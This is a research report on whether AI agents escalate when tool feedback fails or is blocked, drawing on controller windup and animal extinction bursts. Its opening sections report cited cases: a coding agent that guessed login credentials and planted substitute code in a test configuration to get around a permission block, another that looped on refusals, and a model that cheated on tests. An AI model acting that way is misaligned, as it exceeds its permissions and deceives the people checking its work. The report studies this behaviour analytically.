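# Do AI agents escalate when feedback stops arriving?

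## What it means for feedback to fail, and what would count as escalation

An AI agent chooses actions toward a goal, observes the results and chooses again. Most current agents have a large language model at their core and call software tools to run commands, edit files, search databases and send messages. They depend on feedback, which often fails. Services time out, databases return stale records, and permissions block an edit that the task requires. Control engineers call a related problem in simpler machines windup. A controller that keeps adding up its error while its motor or valve is already at its limit builds up a correction it cannot use, then overshoots when the loop works again. It is unsettled whether AI agents do something similar, by trying harder or taking riskier actions when feedback is missing, wrong or always negative.

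In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library. The administrator account owned the folder with the source code, and the agent had no permission to write to it. The first sign of the block appeared at step 12. By step 13, the agent's own tool results showed that only someone with higher privileges could unlock the folder. (Step 13 comes from the paper's appendix; its opening figure puts this point at step 5.) The agent kept going. At step 69 it tried to guess login credentials. At step 74 it planted substitute code in a test configuration file, so that the tests could run against that code instead of the locked source. It reached the step limit at step 80.

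The agent had reason to stop 56 steps before it tried to guess credentials. The record alone does not explain the gap. Repeated refusals may have pushed the agent toward riskier actions, or it may just have worked through the harmless options first.

### The loop that an agent forms

A feedback loop has a goal, an action, a result and an error, which is the difference between the goal and the result. python-control's *Cruise control*, a worked example in the software library's documentation, describes a familiar case. The controller measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold the speed the driver set. When the road climbs, the car slows, the error grows and the controller opens the throttle further. The controller detects the hill only through the car's speed, so a faulty speed measurement produces a faulty throttle setting.

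A language model does not form such a loop on its own. It takes in text and produces text, with no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The rest of the loop comes from a scaffold, the software that runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and sets limits. A tool call is structured text in which the model requests an action, such as running a command or looking up an order. The scaffold carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back to the model, which then produces its next call. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) prefers a similar definition that adds a goal.

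Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the words as synonyms. Hugging Face also describes a narrower usage, where the scaffolding is the instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the code that runs the loop. These parts all affect what the model receives after a failure, so one word is enough for them.

Because of this arrangement, a failed tool call reaches the model only as text in its history, as *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) states explicitly. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use control theory to describe the model as an open-loop component, meaning one without feedback of its own, and the scaffold as the controller that closes the loop. They also argue that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold and not of the model, but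 the comparison with control theory doesn't require a claim that strong.

The comparison has a limit. A speed error is a number that a controller can add up over time, but an agent has to judge from text how far it is from its goal. An ordinary scaffold has no component that sums those judgments, so if anything accumulates in an agent, it does so somewhere less obvious.

### Four kinds of breakdown

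Feedback loops can break down in at least four ways, which discussions of agents often run together.

Under *silent feedback*, the agent receives no response at all. The benchmark *τ-Voice* (2026), which tests voice agents on simulated callers, includes a script for the reverse case, in which the agent goes silent. The caller asks whether the agent is still there, and after two check-ins without a reply, shows frustration and hangs up. For a tool-using agent, the typical case is a request that times out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the server may have completed the action before the connection failed. If the action was a payment, retrying it may send the money twice.

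Language models may rarely get no response at all, because a scaffold can convert a timeout into an error message. Kraishan (2026) classes timeouts as "loud" failures for this reason in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. An experiment with timeouts may therefore measure how a model responds to an error message rather than to silence.

*Wrong feedback* is harder to detect because feedback still arrives and looks normal. A fuel gauge that sticks at half full is an everyday example. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) found an equivalent for agents in a production data service with filters for job seniority and company size. A search for the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same search with "vice_president" returned none. A search for "vp" with the company-size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as with no size filter. Every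 response carried a success code. An agent that receives zero results cannot tell whether no records match or the service interpreted the query incorrectly.

In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), an agent using the model Qwen 3.6 27B had searched for files successfully with one tool until the benchmark changed which tools did what. The old tool then returned empty lists, and the agent kept calling it with slightly different searches. Many papers would call this fault a "silent error", because no error message accompanies the wrong value. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, uses the term in that sense. A silent error is therefore wrong feedback rather than missing feedback, and readers who take it to mean silence will misread a good part of the literature.

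With a *constant failure signal*, the feedback channel works and keeps reporting that the agent has not reached its goal. A payment terminal that declines an expired card five times in a row is working correctly. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, records an example with an agent, in which the model Grok 4.6 was asked only for the status of an order. The agent asked the simulated customer for a PIN, which the task did not require, and then called the authentication tool 18 times, receiving a clear refusal each time. During the loop, the agent also looked up the order and learned that it had arrived, but it kept asking for the same credentials until the 600-second time limit ended the run.

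Because of this difference, studies of blocked tasks can neither establish that agents escalate when feedback stops nor rule it out. An agent that is refused at every step receives true information each time and could use it to stop. An agent that receives nothing does not know whether its last action worked, and it might reasonably wait, try again or check another way.

*Saturation* occurs on the action side of the loop when asking for more no longer produces more. A car on a steep hill with the accelerator on the floor cannot go faster, however far it is below its target speed. A full disk, one of the faults that Chen and colleagues introduced, puts a coding agent in the same position because no number of write commands will save the file. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests a service accepts in a given period, has a similar effect.

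Saturation often comes with a constant failure signal, because the speedometer or error message still shows the shortfall accurately. Textbook windup occurs under these conditions, when the sensor works but the actuator (the part that carries out the action) is at its limit. Blocked-task studies are therefore only indirect evidence about lost feedback, but they are fairly close to the original engineering problem.

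### Effort and risk

*Escalation of effort* means more attempts, calls, messages or spending toward the same goal. *Escalation of risk* means a move to actions that are harder to undo, more harmful or not authorised. The agent that looked up an order wasted 18 calls but did no other damage. The sqlparse agent took dozens of steps without progress, and it also tried to guess credentials and interfered with the tests.

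Extra effort and harmful actions call for different safeguards. A cap on the number of calls limits extra effort, but it does not prevent a harmful call within the cap. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) makes this distinction in its rules for agents that retry. On harmless tasks, an agent passes if it eventually selects a suitable tool and does nothing unsafe before then. On destructive tasks, the first failure counts because a retry cannot undo harm such as a leaked credential. Some cases involve both extra effort and harm. For example, repeating a payment after a timeout looks like extra effort, but it does harm if the original payment went through.

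Repetition alone is not escalation of either kind. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated call with identical arguments and an identical result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts identical calls over three or more consecutive turns, whereas Kraishan counts three or more consecutive calls to the same tool even if the arguments change. *CocoaBench* (2026) distinguishes blind repetition from endless small adjustments, such as scrolling and resizing, made while pursuing a plan that cannot work. Researchers can use these measures to identify stuck agents, but not to tell whether those agents are also speeding up, spending more or taking greater risks.

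"Escalation" also has another meaning in this field. Chen and colleagues use it for an agent that stops and passes its problem to a person, and *CocoaBench* likewise faults agents that do not "escalate" a block. *Handover* is a clearer name for this behaviour, which is nearly the opposite of the one this report examines.

### Three tests for windup

If the comparison with windup holds, escalation should increase with the number of failures, which can be tested. Escalation should be measured as a rate, such as calls per minute or spending per attempt, because a running total of calls can only rise. Task difficulty could confound the test, since hard tasks may produce both more failures and more effort. To avoid this problem, Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, took unfinished runs, inserted extra failed turns into the history and let the agent continue from the same state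 with the same number of actions left. As a control, they inserted neutral turns of equal length. They measured task success rather than escalation, but the same design would work for both.

Severity should also grow as failures mount, with actions becoming more harmful or harder to undo. One risky action late in a long run is weak evidence of this. If an agent has a constant 1 per cent chance of making a risky request at each step, the chance of at least one such request over 67 steps, as many as the sqlparse agent took after step 13, is 1 − 0.99^67, or about 49 per cent. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own comparisons, runs that end earlier leave fewer opportunities for unsafe requests. A rising chance per step, or a progression from mild violations to serious ones, would be better evidence.

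*Carry-over*, which is escalated behavior that continues after the block lifts, is the most informative test because it separates windup from ordinary persistence. An agent shows carry-over if it keeps sending duplicate requests after the service has recovered, or keeps bypassing a permission check after it has been granted the permission. An agent that pushes hard against a block but returns to normal once it lifts was only persistent. Extra checking after a fault does not count as carry-over, because it is a sensible response to an unreliable tool.

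Carry-over is also hard to test, because feedback has to fail for some time and then return. Kraishan injected a single fault per run and let later calls work normally, which left little chance for any effect to build up. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, the lasting barriers never lifted, so there was no recovery to observe.

### Rival explanations

Several mechanisms could produce escalation, and more than one may operate at once. The mechanism most like windup is a stored quantity that builds up. One candidate is the agent's history, where failed calls and their error messages remain and affect later decisions. Wang and colleagues measure the share of the history that such text occupies. Another candidate is the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a pattern of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds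 to the concept "desperate". In one impossible programming task, the pattern strengthened after each failure and subsided once a cheating solution had passed the tests.

Option exhaustion does not require the agent to store any quantity. On this account, the agent takes a riskier action only because it has tried the safer ones and they have failed, much as a person without a key tries the back door before breaking a window.

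Instructions may also pressure an agent to persist. Kraishan's prompt told agents to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and an agent that persists under such a prompt may be following instructions.

The last possibility is that the agent imitates people. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people who get no answer, lose patience and do something drastic. Anthropic suggests that a model may fall back on emotional patterns from this material in situations its developers did not anticipate.

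## How a controller winds up, and how engineers prevent it

Windup requires a stored quantity that grows while the feedback loop is broken. In an industrial controller, this quantity is a single number in memory, so engineers can work out how fast it grows, how long it will distort the controller's behaviour afterwards, and how to reduce it. It is only a hypothesis that AI agents have such a quantity.

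### Where the stored number comes from

Most industrial controllers follow some version of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, which found that 97 per cent of regulatory controllers used it. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers often leave it out, and windup does not depend on it, so the shorter proportional-integral (PI) law is enough here:

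u = Kp·e + I

The command u goes to the actuator. The error e is the target minus the measurement, and Kp is a fixed gain. The integral term I is the controller's running total, and at every step the controller adds a fraction of the latest error to it:

new I = old I + Ki·e

The proportional term therefore depends only on the present error, while I depends on every error since the controller started.

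Engineers accept this memory because a purely proportional controller usually stops short of its target. A heater whose power is proportional to the error needs some error to produce any heat. In one of Åström and Murray's simulations, proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5 left permanent errors of 50, 33 and 17 per cent of the requested change. Raising the gain further made the system oscillate, and at a gain of 8 it became unstable. An integral term removes the leftover error because I stops changing only when e is zero, so if the system settles, it settles on the target.

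This guarantee assumes that some command within the actuator's range can bring the error to zero. If no such command exists, the error persists and I grows at every step without limit.

### A heater and an open window

Suppose an electric heater can deliver at most 4 kilowatts, and its controller updates once a minute. To isolate the effect, suppose the controller uses only integral action, with Ki = 0.1 and I starting at zero. On a cold day, an open window keeps the room 10 degrees below target for 20 minutes. Each minute adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to I. After four minutes the command reaches 4 kilowatts, the heater's maximum. After 20 minutes the command is 20 kilowatts, five times what the heater can deliver.

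Then someone shuts the window. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the room immediately warms to 5 degrees above target and stays there. The error is now −5, so I falls by 0.5 a minute and takes 40 minutes to return to zero. For the first 32 of those minutes, the command is still above what the heater can deliver, so the heater runs at full power in a room that is already too warm. A real room would keep warming during that time, which would worsen the overshoot, and the larger negative error would make I fall faster.

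Reaching the target does not reduce the integral. If the room had warmed to exactly the right temperature, the error would have been zero, so I would have stayed at 20 and the heater would have stayed on. Only an error of the opposite sign reduces I, so a wound-up integral controller has to overshoot before it can recover. The textbook chapter *PID Control* simulates a more severe case, in which a large change of target drives the actuator to its limit. The output overshoots, and the command then swings between the actuator's two limits several times before the system settles.

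The delay also depends on how long the block lasted. In the heater example, a block of N minutes (with N at least 4) causes 2N − 8 further minutes at full power, so opening the window for 20 minutes causes 32 further minutes, and opening it for 40 causes 72. Carry-over that grows with the length of the preceding failure is a distinctive sign of windup, and experimenters could look for it in agents.

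Åström and Murray simulate the same effect in a car with cruise control. Five seconds into the run, the car reaches a 6-degree slope and loses speed, and the controller opens the throttle fully. Even then, the engine delivers only slightly more torque than the slope requires, so the car recovers its speed slowly. The error reaches zero at 25 seconds, but the throttle stays fully open because of the accumulated integral. The car's speed rises well above the set speed and settles only at about 40 seconds.

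Control Global's *The power of external-reset feedback* describes a batch reactor that starts up with the integral term already at 100 per cent. The temperature overshoots its target even when the contents are inert. If the reaction gives off heat, the overshoot is larger and the plant may lose the product.

### Why a proportional controller cannot wind up

A proportional controller with Kp = 1 has no integral term. If it ran the heater instead, the command would be 10 kilowatts when the room is 10 degrees too cold, and the heater would deliver 4. If the room stays that cold, the command is still 10 after 20 minutes or 20 hours. Once the room is 5 degrees too warm, the command becomes −5 and the heater switches off at the next update.

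Both heaters run at full power from the fourth minute until the window closes, so an observer can't tell which one has the integral term until the room becomes too warm. The proportional controller is a simple model of an agent that persists but shows no carry-over.

Other forms of controller memory can go wrong besides the integral term. More advanced controllers contain an observer, which estimates the machine's state from the commands sent and the measurements received. Åström and Murray point out that when the actuator saturates, the machine receives a smaller action than the one commanded, but an ordinary observer still receives the commanded one, so its estimate is based on a false record. Their remedy is to give the observer the delivered action. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Anti-Windup in PID Control* that any internal state, including the filters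 on a derivative term, can become inconsistent with a saturated command. An agent's history of past calls might go wrong in a similar way.

### Three ways to stop the growth

Some of the earliest controllers needed no protection against windup, according to *PID Control*. A motor moved the valve directly, and the motor's position was the integral, so integration stopped when the valve reached its limit. Later designs kept the integral in a separate circuit or in software, where it could keep growing after the valve had stopped moving. Manufacturers of analogue controllers invented methods to prevent windup and often kept them as trade secrets, so engineers had to rediscover the problem when they moved to computers. *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It* (Åström and Rundqwist, 1989) unified the ad hoc methods in one general procedure.

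A crude precaution is to restrict changes to the target so that the controller's output never exceeds what the actuator can deliver. *PID Control* notes that these limits tend to be too conservative and don't protect against disturbances. Restricting changes to the thermostat setting would not have helped with the open window. The usual remedies change how the controller updates I.

**Clamping** caps the integral at the actuator's limit. In the heater example, I climbs to 4 and stays there. When the error changes to −5, I falls to 3.5 at the next update and the heater starts to ease off. It reaches zero after 8 minutes instead of 40.

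**Conditional integration** switches the adding on and off. In its simplest form, the controller updates I only while the command is within the actuator's range. Many engineers call this "integrator clamping". In the heater example, I rises to 4, which is within range, and then to 5, which is out of range, so updating stops. When the room becomes too warm, I should fall. But the command is still 5, so the rule blocks every update, including those that would bring the command back into range, and the heater stays at full power indefinitely.

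A proportional term would often fix this controller, because a negative error would pull the total command back within range. But *PID Control* warns that simple switching rules can leave a controller with a permanent error if I is large when integration stops. Engineers can avoid this by blocking only the updates that would push the command further past the limit. With that rule, I again stops at 5, but a negative error can reduce it, and the command is back at 4 after two minutes.

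**Back-calculation** lets the controller go on adding errors but drains the total at the same time. The controller compares the action it commanded with the action the actuator delivered, and feeds the gap back into the integral at a rate of 1/Tt:

new I = old I + Ki·e + (delivered − commanded)/Tt

The tracking time constant Tt, measured here in minutes, sets the speed of the drain. While the actuator can do what the controller asks, the gap is zero and the extra term has no effect. Let Tt = 2 in the heater example. Once I reaches 5, the error still adds 1 a minute, but the gap of −1 removes 0.5, so I rises only to 5.5. It then goes to 5.75 and 5.875, and settles where the two effects cancel:

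0.1 × 10 + (4 − I)/2 = 0, so I = 6

The integral settles at 6 instead of climbing to 20, however long the window stays open. When the error becomes −5, both terms reduce the integral. It drops to 4.5 after one minute and 3.75 after two, and the heater leaves its limit.

The methods differ more when the controller also has a proportional term. Suppose Kp = 1 and I is capped at 4. The command is then e + 4, which stays above the limit until the room has passed its target, so the heater runs at full power until then. Under back-calculation, the *total* command settles at 6. Since the proportional term contributes 10, the integral settles at −4. If the room then warms quickly to within 5 degrees of its target, the command drops to about 1 kilowatt, so the heater reduces power before the room reaches the target.

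Easing off early prevents overshoot, but it can make the room slow to reach its target. Tt controls this trade-off, and its best value varies a good deal. Caparroz and colleagues compared several methods for choosing it in simulations of PI controllers on simple processes with a time delay, and scored each method by its summed absolute error. A common rule of thumb sets Tt equal to the controller's integral time, Kp/Ki. When a disturbance pushed the process off target, this rule did badly at low saturation, and faster draining did better. When the target was out of reach, the rule was generally the best choice, and at high saturation the wrong method could be up to 15 times worse.

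The simulations of unreachable targets are the closest to a blocked task. Caparroz and colleagues tested an existing scheme that drains the integral very slowly at first, then faster once the process has covered a set share of the distance to its target. The scheme often performed well when the target was within reach. When the target was unreachable, it performed worst under every condition they studied, because slow draining kept the actuator saturated for longer. Delaying protection in this way works only if the process makes progress. They conclude that no method is best in every situation.

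### Switching between a person and the controller

An integral can also wind up in manual mode, a feature of many controllers that lets an operator set the actuator directly. If the controller keeps integrating meanwhile, it accumulates errors that its own actions did not cause and cannot correct.

Suppose the operator holds the heater at 1 kilowatt for 20 minutes while the room is 5 degrees too cold. The integral term, I, starts at zero and rises by 0.5 a minute to 10. When the operator switches back to automatic, the heater jumps from 1 kilowatt to full power, although nothing in the room has changed.

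Bumpless transfer prevents this jump. Åström and Murray describe a design that reuses the back-calculation path. In manual mode, the controller treats the operator's setting as the delivered action and feeds back the gap between that setting and its own command. With Tt = 2, the integral in the example settles at 2 instead of 10, and the switch moves the heater from 1 kilowatt to 2. The remaining step is Tt·Ki·e = 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1 kilowatt. It disappears if the operator has brought the room to its target before switching back.

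Windup can also occur when one controller supervises another. In a cascade, a primary controller sets the target for a secondary one, which moves the actuator. *PID Control* lists three situations in which the primary controller can wind up: an operator puts the secondary controller in manual mode, the secondary controller uses a target of its own, or the secondary controller's command saturates. In each case, the primary controller's output has no effect even though it has not reached a limit, so the primary controller needs a signal from the secondary one to detect this.

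### What anti-windup leaves unchanged

The table compares the methods on the integral-only heater, after 20 minutes with the window open.

| Method | Integral when the window closes | Heater output just before | Further minutes until the command is 4 kW or less | Minutes until the integral reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 4 kW | 32 | 40 |
| Clamping | 4 | 4 kW | 0 | 8 |
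| Conditional integration, simple rule | 5 | 4 kW | never | never |
| Conditional integration, blocking only harmful updates | 5 | 4 kW | 2 | 10 |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 2 | 6 | 4 kW | 2 | 10 |

The heater's output before the window closes is the same in every row. In this example, each controller reaches full power after four minutes and stays there until the error changes. Anti-windup shortens the recovery, but it does not reduce the controller's output while the loop is broken.

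Full power is the right response when the thermometer works and the room is cold. But suppose the thermometer sticks at 10 degrees below target while the room grows hot. Back-calculation keeps the integral near 6, so the controller will recover soon after someone replaces the thermometer. Until then, the heater runs at full power, as it would without any protection against windup.

These remedies can miss a smaller false error for a long time. Suppose the heater is holding the room steady at 2 kilowatts when the thermometer sticks at 1 degree below target. The integral rises by 0.1 a minute, and after 20 minutes the heater has gone from 2 kilowatts to 4. None of the methods is triggered, because the heater delivers the power the controller commands throughout.

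instrumentation.co.za, a trade publication's site, gives a case in which the measurement is correct but the action has no effect. A pipe has a control valve and, in series with it, an isolating valve that someone has closed. If the controller stays in automatic and the measured value drops to zero, the integral starts growing at once to remove an error that the control valve cannot affect. Clamping would stop the integral when the control valve was fully open. It would not stop the valve from opening, and whoever reopened the isolating valve would release the full flow.

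Any version of anti-windup for agents would have the same gap, so limiting what an agent does during a failure requires a separate safeguard.

### When a command or a reading goes missing

Control engineers treat lost data as a separate problem, partly because many modern control loops run over wireless networks. Messages can be lost in either direction, and the two cases need different solutions.

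If the controller's command fails to reach the actuator, the actuator can repeat the last command it received or fall back to zero. Repeating seems better, since the right command now is probably close to the right command a moment ago. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two options mathematically. In its model, each command is lost independently with probability ν. For each option, the paper calculates the controller that minimizes a sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the commands, with adjustable weights.

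Neither option always wins. Take a system whose deviation from the target grows by a factor a = 1.2 at each step without control. If large commands cost nothing, the expected total cost from a starting deviation of 1 is

zero: 1/(1 − νa²)

hold: (1 − ν²a²)/(1 − νa²)²

When half the commands are lost, the penalty is about 3.6 for falling back to zero and 8.2 for holding the last command. Holding does worse because, after two or more losses in a row, the held command keeps responding to a deviation that may no longer exist, and the system overshoots or oscillates. Holding does better when large commands are heavily penalised and losses are rare, because it gives a smoother sequence of actions. Falling back to zero does better again as losses approach the rate at which neither option can stabilise the system, about 69 per cent in this example.

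The best controllers also differ in strength. With half the commands missing, the best controller responds with 1.2 times the deviation if the actuator falls back to zero, but only 0.375 times if the actuator holds its last command. When old commands will persist through an outage, the controller has to act more gently before the outage begins, which anti-windup doesn't make it do.

The model has two limits in practice. It assumes that losses are independent, which favours holding more than real outages do, because those often come in bursts. Schenato left bursts for later work. A zero command can also do harm. In the example it means doing nothing while the deviation grows by 20 per cent a step, and for a heater in winter it could mean frozen pipes. Guo, Xu and Wang (2010), in *Zero signal and last available signal strategies comparison for H control*, used a different measure of performance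 and reached the stronger conclusion that zero was never worse than holding. A third option is to estimate the contents of the missing message. Henriksson (2014) proposed a receiver-side filter that predicts samples from past data during a loss, and found in simulations and experiments that it could improve control considerably.

A lost reading is more closely related to windup, because the controller keeps calculating. *DeltaV v11 PID Enhancements for Wireless* (2016), a white paper from the automation company Emerson, explains that a traditional PID controller recomputes its integral every time it runs, whether or not a new measurement has arrived. If the last reading was below target, the controller adds that same error to the integral each time it runs.

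"Holding the last value" can therefore mean holding the last *reading* or holding the *integral*. If the heater's controller holds the last reading, at 1 degree below target, its output climbs from 2 kilowatts to 4 in 20 minutes, as with the stuck thermometer. If it holds the integral, its output stays at 2 kilowatts for the whole outage.

Jianping Song and other researchers at the University of Texas and Emerson took the second approach in *Improving PID Control with Unreliable Communications* (2006). Emerson's *PID Control in Wireless Networks* (2007) explains the problem they addressed, which is that the loop keeps executing and winds up when communication fails. The researchers made the calculation depend on the time since the last measurement arrived.

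*Using Wireless Measurements in Control Applications*, by Blevins, Nixon and Zielinski, describes the version that Emerson sells as PIDPlus. It builds on an old way of producing integral action, in which the controller passes its own output through a lagging filter and adds the filtered value to the proportional term. When the system settles, the filtered value equals the output, so the proportional term must be zero, and therefore the error must be too. In PIDPlus, the controller keeps using the filter's last value until a new measurement arrives, and only then uses an updated one.

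The filter catches up after an outage much more safely than an ordinary integral does. However long the outage lasts, the filter's stored value can approach the last output but not pass it, while an integral fed the same outdated error would grow in proportion to the length of the outage. In time t, the filter closes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/Ti) of the gap to a constant input, where Ti is its time constant. It closes 63 per cent of the gap in an outage as long as Ti, and 95 per cent in one three times as long.

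The derivative term needs a similar correction. Suppose a controller runs once a second and a reading changes by 6 degrees during a 60-second outage. When feedback returns, a traditional controller divides the whole change by one second and gets a slope of 6 degrees per second, so its command spikes. PIDPlus divides by the 60 seconds that elapsed and gets the average slope of 0.1 degrees per second.

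Blevins and colleagues compared PIDPlus with an ordinary PID controller working from a frozen reading, in a test where the measurement was lost while the process was moving to a new target. PIDPlus recovered better. They also ran it on a stripper column, a tower for separating chemicals, at the University of Texas. Control was about as good as with wired sensors, although PIDPlus used only a tenth as many flow readings and a sixth as many pressure readings. The column trial mainly tested infrequent readings. There is less evidence on outages, only one plotted example from the company that sells PIDPlus.

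Holding the integral also assumes that the process can safely go without correction until the next reading. Emerson's white paper warns that with updates every 30 or 60 seconds, the pressure in a vessel may approach its alarm or relief settings before the next reading arrives. Problems in compressors and turbines can develop faster than even the quickest wireless updates. In such processes, holding the output steady is not a safe response to lost feedback.

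The fallback is often a person. Blevins's *PID Advances in Industrial Control* describes a survey of seven areas of a petrochemical complex, which found that between 48 and 77.5 per cent of control loops were in use as designed. Blevins names broken or unreliable sensors as one of the most obvious reasons for the low figures.

### The information each remedy needs

Clamping and conditional integration need the actuator's limit. Back-calculation needs the delivered action, which comes from a sensor on the actuator or, more often, from a mathematical model of it. A wrong model weakens the protection. If the controller clamps the integral at 10 kilowatts when the heater can deliver only 4, the integral is still at 10 when the window closes, and the heater runs at full power for another 12 minutes. If the model's limit is too low, the controller doesn't use all the power the heater can deliver.

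Information about the limit does not help the controller handle a missing or invalid reading, so it needs a separate signal for that. Under IEC 61804, an international standard for industrial control functions, each measurement carries a status. Blevins lists Bad, Uncertain and Limited among the status values that indicate a problem with the measurement. An engineer can program the controller to respond to such a status by holding its integral, falling back to a set output or calling an operator.

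Silence is harder to interpret, because some wireless sensors save battery power by sending a reading only when the value has changed by more than a set amount. A quiet sensor may therefore mean a steady process or a dead link. Blevins and colleagues recommend a scheme that also sets a maximum interval between messages, which removes most of the ambiguity. If that interval passes without a reading, the controller can treat the silence as a fault.

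A sensor stuck at a plausible value passes all these checks if it keeps sending that value on time with a good status. Detecting the fault requires a second source of information, such as another sensor or a test of whether the reading still changes when the actuator moves.

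## What animals and reinforcement-learning programs do when reward stops

The heater's controller follows the same rule however often it fails, but an animal that has learned to press a lever for food can change its behaviour when the food stops. Psychologists have studied those changes for decades. Programs that learn from reward can also change their behaviour, and their arithmetic is simple enough to follow step by step.

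### Extinction and its side effects

Psychologists use *extinction* to mean any procedure that ends the link between a response and its reward, as *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a review of criticisms of behaviour therapy, explains. Usually the experimenter or therapist withholds the reward. Responding eventually declines, but it may first rise temporarily (an *extinction burst*). The animal may also try a wider range of responses (*extinction-induced variability*) or attack more often (*extinction-induced aggression*). A burst resembles escalation of effort, and aggression is the nearest animal counterpart to escalation of risk.

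Variability is easy to see when an animal has several levers. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes an experiment in which only the middle lever of a row produced food. Most of the rats' stray presses landed on the levers next to it. During extinction, their presses became more variable across the row. When the researchers put the rats back in the original training setting, the old pattern returned briefly, and then the presses became more variable again.

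Bursts are less common than many researchers had assumed. *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (Lerman and Iwata, 1995) found a burst in 24 per cent of 113 sets of data from applied research. The rate was 36 per cent when extinction was the only treatment and 12 per cent when therapists combined it with other procedures. In 2024, Muething and colleagues reported the same overall rate in clinic cases, according to Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour therapists.

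Side effects were more frequent among people in treatment for self-injury. Lerman, Iwata and Wallace examined 41 data sets in *Side effects of extinction* (1999) and found bursts or increased aggression in nearly half. Again, these effects were much rarer when extinction was part of a larger treatment package. The figure of nearly half is a poor guide to how often a typical learner turns aggressive, because it combines bursts with aggression and comes from people who already had a serious behaviour problem.

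All of these rates depend on how researchers define a burst and on the time window they use. Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only when responding exceeded its highest level from the period when it still earned a reward, which *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* describes as a demanding standard. Nist and Shahan (2021) found more bursts when they scored sessions minute by minute than when they used whole-session totals, because averaging over a whole session can hide a brief rise.

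Some apparent bursts may have causes other than extinction. *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* measured how hard people pressed a button, in two-minute sessions with two-minute breaks between them. Several participants pressed unusually hard at the start of a session even while still earning rewards. If extinction had begun straight after a break, a researcher could have mistaken this restart effect for a burst.

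Drug experiments have produced some of the largest increases in responding. In *Menthol facilitates the intravenous self-administration of nicotine in rats*, rats licked a spout to receive nicotine with a menthol cue. When the nicotine stopped, they licked six times as much as in the last drug session, and the increase lasted for the next two sessions. Rats that had received saline with the menthol showed no burst. Two earlier nicotine studies also found no burst when comparing whole sessions. Mice in *Intravenous fentanyl self-administration in male and female C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice* pressed more in the first extinction session and much less by the seventh.

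The review *What is an extinction burst?* calls the burst "often cited but infrequently analyzed". Bursts do occur, and some are dramatic, but the clinical data don't support expecting one every time a reward stops.

### Why responding sometimes rises

One traditional explanation is that a missing reward frustrates the animal and so energises it. This frustration would be the closest animal equivalent of windup, particularly if it built up with each unrewarded response. A newer explanation doesn't require frustration and starts from the matching law, which holds that animals divide their time among activities in proportion to the value of each.

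Suppose a rat divides its time in proportion to the value of each activity, with pressing a lever worth 4, eating the food it produces worth 4, and everything else in the cage worth 2. The rat spends 40 per cent of its time pressing (4/10). When the food stops, the rat can no longer spend time eating, so the share spent pressing rises to 67 per cent (4/6), even though the rat wants the food no more than before. As the value of pressing falls with experience, say to 1, the share drops to 33 per cent (1/3).

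If another source of food keeps the rat busy eating, the jump should shrink. Shahan and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in an experiment whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *The extinction burst*. When the reward for pressing stopped, some rats got no alternative, while others could earn either one or six pellets another way. The rats without an alternative showed a robust burst. An alternative made bursts rarer and smaller, and six pellets had more effect than one. The clinical reviews had suggested the same benefit, but therapists may have chosen extinction alone for different kinds of cases, a problem the experiment avoids.

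Toler (2025), in *Extinction Bursts Reexamined*, tested the role of eating time more directly. Rats and pigeons received food after every response until the food stopped. Raw counts showed a burst in every animal, but the bursts disappeared once Toler excluded the responses that would have overlapped with eating. In a second experiment, pigeons had bursts most often when eating suddenly became impossible. Bursts were weaker when food still arrived, either for free or for a different response.

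Freed time is probably not the whole explanation. In *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026), 20 rats went through repeated periods of extinction after earning three pellets for each response. Bursts persisted from one period to the next when they restored access to the food, and faded when they didn't. Every period freed time the rats would have spent eating, so the difference must have come from what they had learned about the results of bursts. No burst appeared when the rats later had to make a new kind of response. For AI agents, the comparable question is whether training has rewarded them for persisting through failures.

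Whether people persist also depends on conditions before the reward stops. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* (Lambert, Hayward and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier trial with 69 adults with disabilities. Participants who had received only one reward just before the rewards stopped were more likely to persist than those who had consumed nearly as much as they wanted. The difference was larger when each reward had required more work. No single condition in the trial eliminated bursts.

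The newer study covers 90 adults, nearly all of whom earned a snack or music by rolling dice. Those who had been willing to work harder for their reward also tended to persist longer without it, but the relationship was too weak for clinicians to use. Lambert and colleagues also divided the number of unrewarded responses by the number that used to earn a reward, a measure that could be useful for studying AI agents. Someone who makes 20 responses after a schedule of four per reward has missed five expected rewards. This ratio is a better count of failures than elapsed time. It is also better than raw attempts when some tasks normally need several calls to succeed.

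### Bursts fade and windup grows

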